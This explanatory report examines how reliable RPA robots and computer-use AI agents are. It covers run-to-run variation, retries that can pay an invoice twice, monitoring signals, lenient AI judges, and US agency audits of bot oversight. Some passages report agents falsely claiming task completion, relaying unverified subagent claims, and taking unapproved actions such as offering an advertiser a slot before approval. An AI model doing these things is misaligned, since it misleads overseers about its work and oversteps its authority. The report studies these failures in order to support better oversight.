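A language model normally chooses each piece of its output partly at random from the likely options, so the same screenshot can lead to different actions. Operators can instead make the model always choose the most likely option. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried this with three open models. They also had each model write a plan once and follow it in every run. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in all three runs.

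| Model | Normal randomness | No sampling randomness | No sampling randomness, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |

Removing the randomness helped OpenCUA and UI-TARS but hurt Qwen. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that removing it can make an agent less able to adapt to small variations on the screen.

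Removing sampling randomness didn't make any of the models fully repeatable. OpenCUA succeeded in 25.9% of individual runs but solved only 18.0% of tasks all three times, so some tasks still had mixed results. Differences between the screens probably explain much of this. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GUI-HARVEST* that two clean restarts of the same virtual machine a minute apart produce different first screenshots. The clock has changed, a notification may have appeared, and the computer may have drawn the edges of letters slightly differently. In one of their examples, two runs were the same for four steps, diverged at the fifth and ended with opposite scores.

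Most scripts ignore the clock in the corner of the screen, but an agent's model processes the whole screenshot, so even an irrelevant detail can change its next action and therefore the next screenshot. Over three runs of OSWorld with a limit of 15 steps, Yang and colleagues found that some tasks scored zero in one run and above zero in another. This happened on 12.4% of tasks with GPT-5, 12.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20.4% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

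#### Clearer instructions

Some variation between runs comes from ambiguity in the request. One OSWorld task is to "Make Times New Roman the default Font". GPT-5 sensibly changed the default for the open document, but the scoring program checked the default for all future documents. An agent that interprets such a request differently from run to run will pass on some runs and fail on others.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions to state what the scoring program would check. In a separate experiment, they let agents retry up to five times after a failure. All the agents were told that they had failed, and some also got feedback from a simulated user about what was wrong. The table again shows the share of tasks solved in all three runs.

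| Model | Original instructions | Clearer instructions | Retries, told only of failure | Retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with clearer instructions did slightly better than up to five plain retries. Kimi gained much more from retrying.

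An office probably wouldn't see gains quite this large from clearer instructions, because GPT-5 had access to the scoring code when it rewrote the study's instructions. One task asked for five addresses, but the scoring program accepted exactly three. The agent failed all three runs with the original instruction and passed all three when the rewrite asked for three addresses. Its original answers may have been fine, and the rewrite only matched the instruction to a faulty check. The researchers also had to correct 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions by hand because those rewrites made the task impossible or gave away the answer.

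The general lesson that specific instructions make runs more repeatable still seems sound. If patient 4471's record has fields for a home number and a mobile number, an agent told to "change the phone number" has to guess which one, and it may guess differently on the next run. Telling it to "change the mobile number" removes that ambiguity.

The retry results depend on the experiment's scoring program, which detected every failure and triggered the next attempt. Live work often lacks such a check, so when an agent in a clinic wrongly reports success, nothing triggers a retry.

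In addition to the clearer instructions, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave agents a plan based on the agents' own earlier runs. After two rounds, GPT-5's three-run figure had risen from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%, while Claude's had fallen from 67.3% to 66.2%.

#### Newer models

GPT-6 Astra does much better on short screen tasks than the GPT-5 agent did. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran it five times on each of 50 tasks chosen to represent OSWorld. It scored 90.8% on average, give or take 1.8 points. An average this high leaves less room for tasks that succeed on some runs and fail on others, but it doesn't show how many tasks succeeded all five times.

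Results seem less repeatable on longer, less tightly defined work, although the best recent evidence comes from agents that use software tools instead of the screen. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated working day in an organisation whose other staff were also AI models. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 68.2% of the tasks on a single run. Over three runs, it passed 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. The benchmark includes only tasks that at least one of four models failed during its development, so agents may do better on ordinary office work.

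The failures weren't all harmless. GPT-6.2 Astra passed some runs and failed others on 32 tasks. On 16 of those tasks, in at least one failed run, the agent did something it wasn't supposed to do, rather than just leaving work unfinished.

The choice of measure can change which model looks best. On one group of 48 analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 led on pass@3, succeeding at least once in three attempts on 23 tasks, compared with 18 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable led on pass^3, succeeding in all three attempts on 16 tasks, compared with 14 for Sonnet, though a two-task lead could easily be chance. The gap between the two measures can be much larger with more attempts. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking workflows, a Gemini model passed 19 of 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts, but passed none of them all eight times.

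### When a robot should try again

RPA developers usually decide whether to retry by the type of exception. UiPath's *Handling Errors*, an undated article from a large RPA vendor, distinguishes two types. In a business exception, the case itself falls outside the robot's rules. For example, a robot that may process cheques only up to $1,000 receives one for $3,000. The robot should report the cheque for human review and move on to the next one, since retrying won't change the amount. In an application exception, the robot can't connect to a program it needs. The program may be down for maintenance, or the failure may be a fluke, so UiPath suggests automatically sending another robot to try again.

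Applied to the phone-number task, the distinction works well until the robot has already clicked Save.

| What happened | Type of exception | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The new number is missing a digit | Business | Ask the receptionist for the right number |
| The records program won't open | Application | Try again in a few minutes |
| The program froze after the robot clicked Save | Application | Find out whether it saved the number, then decide |

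Getting the first row right matters more with agents. A script that retries with a bad number will normally fail the same way again, but an agent may try a different route and get the form accepted with wrong data, perhaps by adding a digit to the number.

### Paying the same invoice twice

The third row matters much more when the form makes a payment. Suppose the clinic owes a supplier £480 for invoice 2071. The robot fills in the bank's payment form, clicks Pay and waits for a confirmation that never appears. The request may never have reached the bank, or the bank may have made the payment and the connection failed before the confirmation page loaded. The robot's screen looks the same in both cases. If the robot tries again, it will pay the correct £480 in the first case but a total of £960 in the second.

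Programmers call a step idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting patient 4471's phone number is idempotent, because typing the same number twice leaves the same number in the record. Paying an invoice, sending an email and adding a new patient generally are not. Even an idempotent step can do harm if somebody else acts between attempts. If a receptionist corrects the phone number after the robot's first try, the retry will restore the mistake.

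Automatic retries can turn a visible problem into a silent error. Suppose a robot pays 1,000 invoices a month, ten payments end without a confirmation, and the bank has made four of those ten. If the robot retries all ten and every retry succeeds, it will pay those four invoices twice, and its log will show 1,000 completed invoices and no unresolved exceptions.

A safer procedure needs a way to recognise the original payment:

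1. Before the first attempt, the robot gives the payment a unique reference, such as INV-2071, and enters it in the form.
2. If no confirmation appears, the robot opens the bank's list of payments and searches for that reference.
3. If the payment is there, the robot records it as made and doesn't pay again.
4. If it isn't there, the robot waits long enough for a delayed payment to appear and searches again. It retries only if the bank's records show that the first request failed or never arrived.
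5. If the records are unavailable or unclear, the robot stops and passes the case to a person.

It is better still if the bank refuses a second payment with the same reference, because the robot then doesn't have to interpret the list correctly. Many payment APIs offer this protection, but a form designed for people may not.

An agent can pay twice even when automatic restarts are turned off. After the page freezes, the agent takes another screenshot as part of its normal loop. It may see the completed form with the Pay button still showing, conclude that its click missed and click again. The harness would count both clicks as a single run.

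### Undoing half-finished work

Benchmark runs start from a clean copy of the machine, but a retry in live work starts from whatever state the last attempt left. Suppose the clinic's robot has to pay the supplier, mark the invoice as paid in the accounts program and email the supplier, and it stops after the payment. Running the whole task again could pay the supplier twice. The owner can either complete the two remaining steps or reverse the payment. Both options require a reliable record of which steps took effect, which should come from the bank and the accounts program as well as the robot's log.

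Going back also requires a way to reverse each completed step. To restore a phone number, the robot must have saved the old one before overwriting it, and it should check that nobody has edited the record since. When steps depend on one another, it usually has to reverse them starting with the latest. Reversing a payment generally means arranging a refund, which may need the supplier's cooperation.

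A successful retry may leave behind unwanted changes from the failed attempt. In one of the feedback experiments by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 was asked to add a note to a slide but attached a comment instead. After feedback, it typed the text into the speaker notes and passed. The published account of its steps doesn't mention deleting the comment, so the comment may still have been on the slide.

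Some steps cannot be undone. In one *CoworkerBench* task, GPT-6.2 Astra worked as a television programming director after a network broadcast had displaced a local show. In two of its three runs, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one of those runs, it later told the advertiser that no date was confirmed, but the advertiser had already replied as though the slot were available. Barres and colleagues counted that run as a failure despite the correction.

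Developers can limit this kind of damage by reordering the steps. In the invoice task, before it clicks Pay, the robot can check the amount, the supplier's bank details and whether anyone has already paid. It can then leave the email until the bank's records show the payment.

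## Monitoring signals: what logs, exceptions, timings and automated judges can detect

Owners of RPA robots can monitor them in use for failures through signals such as exception counts, activity logs and run times. Each signal reveals only some kinds of failure.

To compare these signals on a difficult case, suppose the clinic's robot has to pay invoice 2071, for £480. Two suppliers have similar names, and the robot copies the account number of the wrong one. The bank's form accepts the number because it belongs to a real account and this bank, unlike many, doesn't compare the payee's name with the account. The robot takes its usual 40 seconds, reaches the confirmation page and logs "completed".

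### Exception counts

An exception count catches crashed programs, missing buttons and invoices above the robot's limit. A payment to the wrong supplier raises no exception, so it counts as a success.

The number of exceptions can fall while a robot gets worse. Suppose a screen change makes the robot halt on 20 cases a day, and a developer responds with a looser locator that sometimes finds the wrong button. The robot then raises fewer exceptions but makes more errors. A sudden drop in exceptions is therefore as worth investigating as a sudden rise.

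A reliability figure may be published without a definition. Berkshire Healthcare's *Home Oxygen Order Forms* gives the "reliability" of Puffer, an NHS robot that files home oxygen prescriptions, as 98% but doesn't define the term. It could mean the share of cases without an exception, the share of time the robot was available or the share of cases the robot got right. The robot also confirms its own steps, so if the 98% depends on those confirmations, it leaves out any error the robot didn't detect.

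### Logs and recordings

An activity log lists the robot's steps and the time of each one. An entry such as "account number entered" looks normal even when the payment is wrong. If the log includes the number itself, staff who later discover the mistake can search for other payments to that account. Logs are therefore most useful once someone suspects a problem.

The log also has to be accurate. In *Towards Intelligent Robotic Process Automation for BPMers*, Agostinelli, Marrella and Mecella (2020) tested ten RPA tools on a purchasing process. They rated the tools' logs on the five-star scale from the Process Mining Manifesto, a 2012 statement by specialists who reconstruct business processes from logs. At the lowest levels of that scale, a log may lack some events or record events that don't match what happened. Four tools got one star, five got two and one got three, and the researchers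 called the logs poor.

The stars are an overall rating, so they don't show how many actions each tool missed or recorded wrongly. The tools have also had six years to improve, and Blue Prism wasn't among the ten. An owner can test a log by watching the robot process a few cases and comparing each step with the log.

Screenshots and recordings can show things a developer never thought to log, such as a pop-up over the form or the wrong patient's name at the top of a record. For invoice 2071, they show a properly completed form with a plausible account number. To find the error, a reviewer would also have to open the invoice and compare the digits.

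### Run times

Run times can reveal problems even when a robot raises no exception. Průcha (2023), in *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control*, studied whether robots with erratic processing times also fail more often. One measure of erratic timing is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Because it is a ratio, it can be used to compare short processes with long ones.

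For a process labelled P2, Průcha lists five sample times of 208, 199, 203, 496 and 488 seconds. Their mean is 318.8 seconds and their standard deviation 141.5, so the coefficient of variation is

141.5 / 318.8 ≈ 0.44.

Five sampled cases from a steadier process, EFP, took 210 to 215 seconds, with a coefficient of variation of 0.009. In another process, P1, four of the five sampled cases took 166 to 182 seconds, but one ended after 8. A robot that finishes that quickly has probably skipped most of the work, so timing is a good way to catch early exits.

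The study covered 12 live processes, ten in banking and two in human resources, with about 90 to 1,650 cases each. Of the measures of spread, the coefficient of mean deviation (the average distance from the mean, divided by the mean) was most closely related to success. Its correlation with the success rate was −0.91, so processes with more variable times tended to complete a smaller share of their cases. The coefficient of variation, calculated from the same results, has a weaker correlation of about −0.75.

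Individual outliers were much less informative. Průcha counted a case as an outlier if its time lay far outside the middle half of the times for that process. The share of outliers had a correlation of only 0.19 with the success rate. Process P10 succeeded in 99% of its cases although 18% of them were outliers. Průcha points out that slow infrastructure can delay a robot without causing errors. An alarm for every unusually slow case might therefore send staff to many cases with nothing wrong.

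The sample has only 12 processes, and one of them strongly affects the result. Průcha describes two benchmark processes that "work perfectly". Their labels suggest that these are EFP and MP, but the results list MP with a 5% success rate and the largest spread of the 12. The calculation clearly used that 5%, because the −0.91 can't be reproduced without it. If MP succeeded every time and its other figures are right, the correlation weakens to about −0.3. If the whole row is wrong, the other 11 processes still give −0.83. The journal version, published under the same title as Průcha (2024), again reports a strong correlation across 12 processes. The relationship may well be real, but an owner shouldn't rely on its exact strength.

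Průcha also doesn't mention comparing completed cases with the original documents. If the success rates came from the robots' own records, the study shows that erratic timing is correlated with failures the robots had already reported. The payment for invoice 2071 took the usual 40 seconds and would count as a success.

### Totals and sampled checks

Reconciliation compares records of the same work in two systems. In its simplest form, it compares the number and total value of payments in the clinic's accounts program with those at the bank. If the accounts program shows 200 payments and the bank shows 201, with £480 more in total, the robot may have paid an invoice twice. The comparison also reveals omitted payments, but not a payment to the wrong supplier, because the number and total value still match.

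The clinic could catch a payment to the wrong account by comparing, for each invoice, the supplier's account number in its own records with the account the bank paid. A state validator makes this kind of comparison after every run. The check fails if the clinic's record of the account number is wrong, and then the clinic may hear about the problem only when the supplier asks for its money.

A sampled check is slower but can catch almost any kind of error, as long as the checker starts from the original invoice. It is more likely to catch errors that repeat. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 payments a month and a member of staff checks 50 at random. If two payments are wrong, the sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. If the robot gets all 40 payments to one supplier wrong, the chance is about 88%.

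This suits robots fairly well, since a fault in a robot's rules tends to affect every similar case. It suits agents less well, because an agent may get the same task right on one run and wrong on the next. Fifty correct payments are also only limited reassurance, since the error rate could still be almost 6%. The clinic could improve its chances of catching errors by always checking certain payments, such as the first one to any new account.

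### How agents' runs fail

Agents produce many of the same signals, but run times are harder to interpret because an agent may take a different route each time. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,019 agent runs that people had labelled as successes or failures, and the failed runs were markedly longer. But a long run can still succeed. In one case from a different benchmark, Claude Opus 5 took 59 steps that were unrelated to the goal but still completed every part of the task.

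*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports an audit of 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models reviewed all the runs, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

The audit found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval: 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the benchmark's check had rejected it. In another 4.7%, the task was impossible or the test environment was broken. One OSWorld task, for example, involved the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. The audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs from WorkArena, a benchmark whose checks read the stored records directly.

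In 122 runs, the agent really had failed. The researchers looked for the earliest decisive mistake in each.

| Type of mistake | Share of real failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and feedback | 39.3% | Repeating a click that has no effect |
| Planning | 35.2% | Ignoring a condition in the instruction |
| Execution | 13.9% | Clicking the wrong control |
| Unclear or other | 11.5% | |

Nine of the 122 failures (7%) began with a click on the wrong place or control, so a monitor that checks only whether each click landed on its target would miss most of the 122. It would also miss the wrong account number, because the agent could type that number accurately into the right field.

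The largest group, at 29.5%, was runs in which the agent repeated an action that wasn't working. In one, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results". A simple program could flag such runs by looking for repeated actions with no change on the screen. The researchers suggest this but haven't tested it, and they warn that a slow page could cause a false alarm.

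These figures depend partly on who does the labelling. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts labelled wrong ranged from 7.7% for one of the models to 20.2% for one group of people. Those runs were chosen to be harder than average. The audit covered only runs recorded as failures, so it can't show how often benchmarks pass a run that failed.

### Scoring a run one subgoal at a time

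A single verdict on a long run doesn't show where the run went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each of which depends on earlier ones. For paying invoice 2071, the subgoals might be to open the invoice, find the supplier, enter the account number and submit the payment. Human annotators marked which subgoal each step of an agent's run was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then made the same judgments for new runs.

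By this method, Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 77.7%. The judging model's verdict on whether the agent had completed a subgoal matched the human label 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second human reviewer.

An average task has about nine subgoals, so independent errors at that rate would affect about 43% of tasks. A two-point gap between agents is therefore probably weak evidence that one is better.

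The model was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist. People marked 15.3% of the relevant steps as aimed at an impossible subgoal, while the model marked 5.1%. Missing them matters because some agents keep trying for a long time. Claude Sonnet 5 spent an average of 39.8 steps on each impossible subgoal it attempted, compared with 9.5 for Opus 5.

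Subgoals help an automated judge catch a wrong payment only if they are specific. Any account number satisfies "enter an account number", so the judge would pass a wrong one. Changing the subgoal to "enter the account number printed on invoice 2071" at least directs the judge to check the number against the invoice.

### How a model judges a run from screenshots

An automated judge is an AI model that decides whether an agent's run succeeded. Researchers use judges because writing a separate checking program for every task takes too much work. The process usually has four steps:

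1. A program gathers the instruction, the screenshots and usually a list of the agent's actions. It may add the agent's reasoning and closing message.
2. It selects some of the screenshots, since a long run may contain hundreds.
3. The model compares this material with the instruction, sometimes using a list of criteria.
4. The model outputs a pass or a fail, usually with reasons.

The designs differ mainly in steps 2 and 3. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three. The judge from the WebVoyager benchmark gets up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the list of actions. WebJudge scores each screenshot for relevance and keeps only a few. The paper's own Universal Verifier writes its criteria before it receives the run, because a model that has seen the run tends to tailor the criteria to what the agent did.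 It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It also scores the run with and without the screenshots, which can expose claims that the screenshots don't support.

To check invoice 2071, a good judge would need one legible screenshot of the invoice's account number and another of the completed form. If the agent got the number from a file it never displayed, no screenshot shows what the number should be. Shrinking the images to save money can also make small digits unreadable.

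Automated judges usually get one screenshot per step, as *CUARewardBench* (2025) notes, so they can miss a brief error message. *WindowsWorld* (2026) reports that its judge wrongly passed steps when the list of actions suggested success but another window covered the real result. It also wrongly failed steps when the agent had reached the right result and then minimised the window. A judge that reads only screenshots also can't tell whether a program saved what it displayed.

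### How often judges pass failed runs

The measured rates vary widely. Rosset and colleagues tested judges on 140 web runs labelled by their own experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models on their 1,019 runs and on a hard subset of 284, mostly runs on which the human annotators had disagreed. In each cell, the first percentage is for the 140 runs or the full 1,019, and the second is for the 106 runs or the hard subset.

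| Judge | Tested by | Failed runs passed | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, with GPT-4o | Rosset and colleagues | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebJudge, with o4-mini | Rosset and colleagues | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | Rosset and colleagues | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Sun and colleagues | 11%, 30% | 9%, 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | Sun and colleagues | 12%, 32% | 8%, 34% |
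| Qwen3-VL-30B | Sun and colleagues | 54%, 98% | 0.2%, 1% |

The Universal Verifier passed only 1% of the failed runs but rejected almost a third of the successful ones. The 1% may be too low, since Rosset and colleagues designed the verifier and also wrote the guidelines that their in-house annotators followed. WebVoyager's older judge showed a similar trade-off when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4o. It passed 10% of the failed runs in the first set instead of 45%, but rejected 44% of the successful ones instead of 24%.

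*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that judges were 76% to 91% accurate over 931 runs of phone tasks. A simple judge with 48 small screenshots did as well as more elaborate ones. Errors tend to fall on runs without obvious failures, where they matter most. When researchers checked 148 verdicts by hand for *MobileGym* (2026), they found 8.1% wrong, but none of these were on the 30 runs that had failed in obvious ways.

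The newest judges may err in the other direction, by reporting mistakes in successful runs. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes a test in which models looked for the mistake in 47 failed agent runs, with 10 successful runs mixed in. GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's o3 found no mistake in 11 and 13 of the failed runs. The GPT-6 judges missed only one, but they also reported mistakes in 8 of the 10 successful runs. Ten runs are too few for a precise rate, but a judge that flags nearly every run wouldn't save a clinic much work.

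Suppose an agent pays 1,000 invoices and gets 50 wrong. A judge with Claude Opus 4.8's rates on the full set would flag about 44 of the wrong payments and miss about six. It would also flag about 85 correct payments. At the hard set's rate for failed runs, it would miss about 15 wrong payments. Invoice 2071 is probably one of the hard cases, because the record of its run looks like that of a completed task.

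#### Why judges are lenient

Sun and colleagues found that in about two-thirds of the judges' errors, the judge had accepted an incomplete task. The judges seemed to rely heavily on the agent's text. When the researchers removed the agent's reasoning and action descriptions, 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judges received altered only 5 to 7% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the same judge with some randomness.

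Screenshots still help judges, especially those with less text. In the phone study by Wang, Gu and colleagues, the simple judge didn't get the agent's reasoning, and going from one screenshot to 48 improved its accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points. In the audit of failure verdicts, one AI reviewer found 14 wrongly rejected runs with screenshots and 8 without them.

Adding more judges helps little. In *OSReward*, a majority vote of the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Passing verdicts from three models are therefore much weaker evidence than three independent checks.

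### The agent's own account

An agent's closing message is weak evidence of what it did, because the model that did the work also writes the message. If the model confuses two suppliers and pays the wrong one, its message will probably still name the right one, because the model hasn't detected the mistake. Two other records don't depend on the model's understanding.

| Record | What it shows for invoice 2071 | What it leaves open |
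|---|---|---|
| The agent's message | The model's description of the payment | Whether the description is true |
| The inputs the harness delivered | The digits typed and where they went | Whether the form accepted them |
| The bank's list of payments | The account that received £480 | Whether the invoice named that account |

The inputs and the bank's list together show what happened, and a comparison with the invoice shows whether it was right.

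Agents' claims of success vary widely in accuracy. *CURA* (2026), a paper about alarms for computer-use agents, compares two agents on the same 361 tasks. The stronger agent's claims of success were correct 80.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the weaker agent. The weaker agent reported failure 142 times, while the stronger one never did, even though it failed 71 tasks.

Agents' claims of success are even less reliable when something interferes with the task. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on web tasks that were deliberately disrupted. Among three agents that worked only through the graphical interface, 65 to 94% of the runs they declared complete had failed. In one run, an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message, and declared the task finished without opening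 the order to check its status.

Coding agents make a mistake much like the wrong payment. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The request concerned a branch in a contributor's separate copy of the project, but the agent had put the work in a new branch of the main project. In that study, 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the agent had achieved.

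AI companies have started to measure this themselves. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models report scores for false claims of completion. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 sometimes passes on its subagents' claims without verifying them. The message a clinic receives may then come from a model that never saw the payment form.

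## Human supervision: who watches, with what access and authority

A warning sign helps only if somebody sees it and can act on it. That takes four jobs, which organisations often treat as one. Owning an automation means answering for its results and deciding what it may do. Monitoring it means examining its logs or output while it is in use. Approving means agreeing to a single action before it happens. Stopping means being able to halt a run and prevent it from restarting.

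| Job | Example at the clinic | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Owning | The practice manager decides which invoices the robot may pay | Authority over the process, and time for it |
| Monitoring | A bookkeeper compares payments with invoices every Friday | Access to the invoices and the bank's records |
| Approving | A receptionist agrees to the payment for invoice 2071 | The invoice and the completed form, side by side |
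| Stopping | Whoever is on duty suspends the robot after a wrong payment | A working control, and permission to use it |

One person can do all four jobs, but doing one doesn't equip anyone for the others. For example, a bookkeeper may find a wrong payment on Friday and have to wait until Monday for someone who can switch the robot off.

A rule that assigns these jobs also isn't evidence that anybody does them. Two US government audits show how much practice can differ from the rule.

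### An agency that deleted its monitoring rules

The General Services Administration (GSA) manages buildings and purchasing for the US government. It began using RPA in 2018 and a year later founded the group through which federal agencies share advice about bots, so it should have been better placed than most to supervise its own bots. The Office of Inspector General (OIG), an independent watchdog inside the agency, examined whether it did. GSA OIG's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) counts 119 active bots in December 2022 and 24 that the agency had retired.

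The agency's own security policy required three kinds of monitoring.

| Requirement | Purpose | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline monitoring | Alert managers if a bot read, wrote or moved more data than it was authorised to | The agency never built it |
| Weekly log reviews | Let each bot's custodian, the employee who runs it, spot errors in its logic or processing | Custodians never had access to the logs |
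| Annual reviews | Decide whether each bot could stay in use | The RPA programme didn't complete them |

On paper, then, somebody read every bot's log each week. Anyone who checked the policy without talking to a custodian would have believed it.

The programme's managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in the policy. They may have been right, since reading 119 logs a week means almost 6,200 reviews a year, which at 15 minutes each is roughly three quarters of a full-time job. But in February 2023, four months into the audit, the agency published a revised policy that dropped all three. The auditors objected that the agency had reacted to their questions without first working out which controls the bots needed.

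Something similar happened with the system security plans, the documents that describe how the agency protects each computer system. The policy required each plan to list the bots that used the system and the data that passed between them. The auditors picked 20 bots, which between them used 16 systems, and read the plans for those systems. None of the 16 met the requirement. Seven didn't mention bots at all, and ten failed to list and authorise the non-human accounts that bots log in with. After learning of this, the agency changed the requirement to "suggested actions". (The auditors chose the 20 bots by judgment, so the result doesn't strictly extend to the other systems, but bots used only 21 systems in total.)

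The third problem was that people kept their access to retired bots. The 24 retired bots had had 56 custodians, and 55 of them kept access beyond the auditors' 14-day limit. Eight still had it at the time of the audit. Seven custodians of one bot that handled personal data kept theirs for almost ten months. The agency had not removed any developer's access to the retired bots or the systems behind them. The programme's director said they hadn't considered how to retire bots when they set up the programme.

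The audit reports no damaged records or misuse of access. It examined the agency's controls rather than the bots' output, so it doesn't measure how often the bots made mistakes. Without the monitoring, the agency couldn't easily have known how often they did either.

#### The agency's reply and the open recommendations

The agency's chief financial officer and chief information officer accepted all seven of the auditors' recommendations but disputed parts of the finding. They wrote that existing controls made it "technically impossible" for a bot to delete thousands of records by mistake before anyone noticed, and that a bot can't delete or overwrite data unless someone has programmed it to. That offers some reassurance about a bot acting outside its programming, but less about ordinary logic errors, because a bot programmed to overwrite phone numbers can overwrite the wrong ones.

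Their reply on access was stronger. They pointed out that the 14-day limit applied to notifying the people who manage accounts, not to removing access, and said that the agency disabled retired bots promptly. On that reading, a custodian who kept access for three weeks may not have broken any rule. But disabling a bot doesn't close an employee's own login to the systems it used, and the agency acknowledged that it should improve how it removes access. It also promised to restore the requirement that security plans cover bots.

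GSA's *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026) lists four of the seven recommendations as still open on 31 March 2026, almost 20 months after the audit. GSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) lists the same four. The agency had moved their due date from July 2025 to 31 August 2026. Both lists predate the new deadline, so they don't show whether the agency met it.

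Writing rules seems to have been quicker for the agency than the other recommended work. The three recommendations no longer on the lists were all for the agency to write a requirement or procedure, such as one for removing access. The four still open are to assess whether its monitoring controls work, enforce its policy, review existing security plans for bot access, and review them again for security controls.

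### Savings that nobody had checked

The GSA had reported that its bots freed more than 240,000 working hours a year. In November 2023, GSA OIG called that figure inaccurate and unreliable because the agency hadn't verified the hours with the people who used the bots. The agency also hadn't tracked what the bots cost. An owner learns about both savings and errors by comparing a bot's reported results with the work, so an agency that hadn't checked with users whether its bots saved time may not have checked whether they did the work correctly.

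The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had a smaller programme in worse condition. It reported 14 bots in use, saving 13,644 hours a year. For *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023), evaluators from HUD's Office of Inspector General asked the offices that were supposed to be using the bots. Seven were in use, and users estimated that they saved 1,015 hours, 7% of the reported total. Of the other seven, two had been abandoned by their offices without being used, three were finished but idle, and two were parts of a process the department had already counted.

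The department's RPA software could store every bot's log in one place, but it wasn't doing so, and neither the officials in charge nor the contractor who ran the system knew. That suggests nobody had tried to read the logs. The department also didn't carry out the annual assessments its policy called for. Only two employees managed the programme, and both had other duties. They didn't know that two of the bots were out of use or that another was doing live work in a test environment. One user said that a bot gave inaccurate results and that the office might go back to doing the work by hand.

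The inspector general of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development cited the General Services Administration (GSA) as an example of what a good programme could achieve. It gave a figure of 430,000 hours saved but noted that it hadn't tested the number. Nine months later, the GSA's own auditors rejected the agency's earlier, smaller claim.

GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) concluded in June that the GSA had taken appropriate action on both recommendations about savings. The reviewers read the new procedures and did limited testing, but didn't publish a new estimate of the hours saved.

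Two agencies, one running a large, experienced programme and the other a small, struggling one, had monitoring rules on file for years that nobody followed. Two cases are too few to show how common such lapses are, and auditors tend to look where they expect trouble.

### What the NHS guidance asks for

The NHS Transformation Directorate's 2022 guidance for the English health service covers much of what the two agencies lacked. It asks organisations to decide at the outset who owns their robots and to define everyone's role. It compares robots to staff who need line management, and gives that job to "bot controllers" or managers, who should check that each robot has run on schedule, start it by hand if it hasn't, and deal with exceptions around the clock. Robots that directly affect clinical services should get extra support.

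The guidance warns that a software update can stop a robot in the middle of critical work, so it calls for plans to do that work manually. Those plans depend on staff who still know how to do the work, and a clinic whose robot has filed referrals for four years may have few left. The guidance also says clinical safety officers, who assess risks to patients from health software, should stay involved after a robot goes live.

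It even suggests using robots to monitor other robots, repair the failures they can and pass the rest to the support team. This would help overnight, but a person still has to notice if the monitoring robot stops.

The guidance does not show what hospitals do in practice. The directorate published it in May 2022, weeks after the hospital trust in east London disclosed its missing patients, and that trust had no head of RPA at the time.

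### Accounts and permissions

An owner can build some of the supervision into the account the agent uses. An agent working in a receptionist's browser can usually do whatever the receptionist can do there, and the patient records program puts the receptionist's name on every change. A separate account lets the clinic tell the agent's changes from the receptionist's, and it can have fewer permissions. An agent that changes phone numbers doesn't need permission to open clinical notes or delete patient records.

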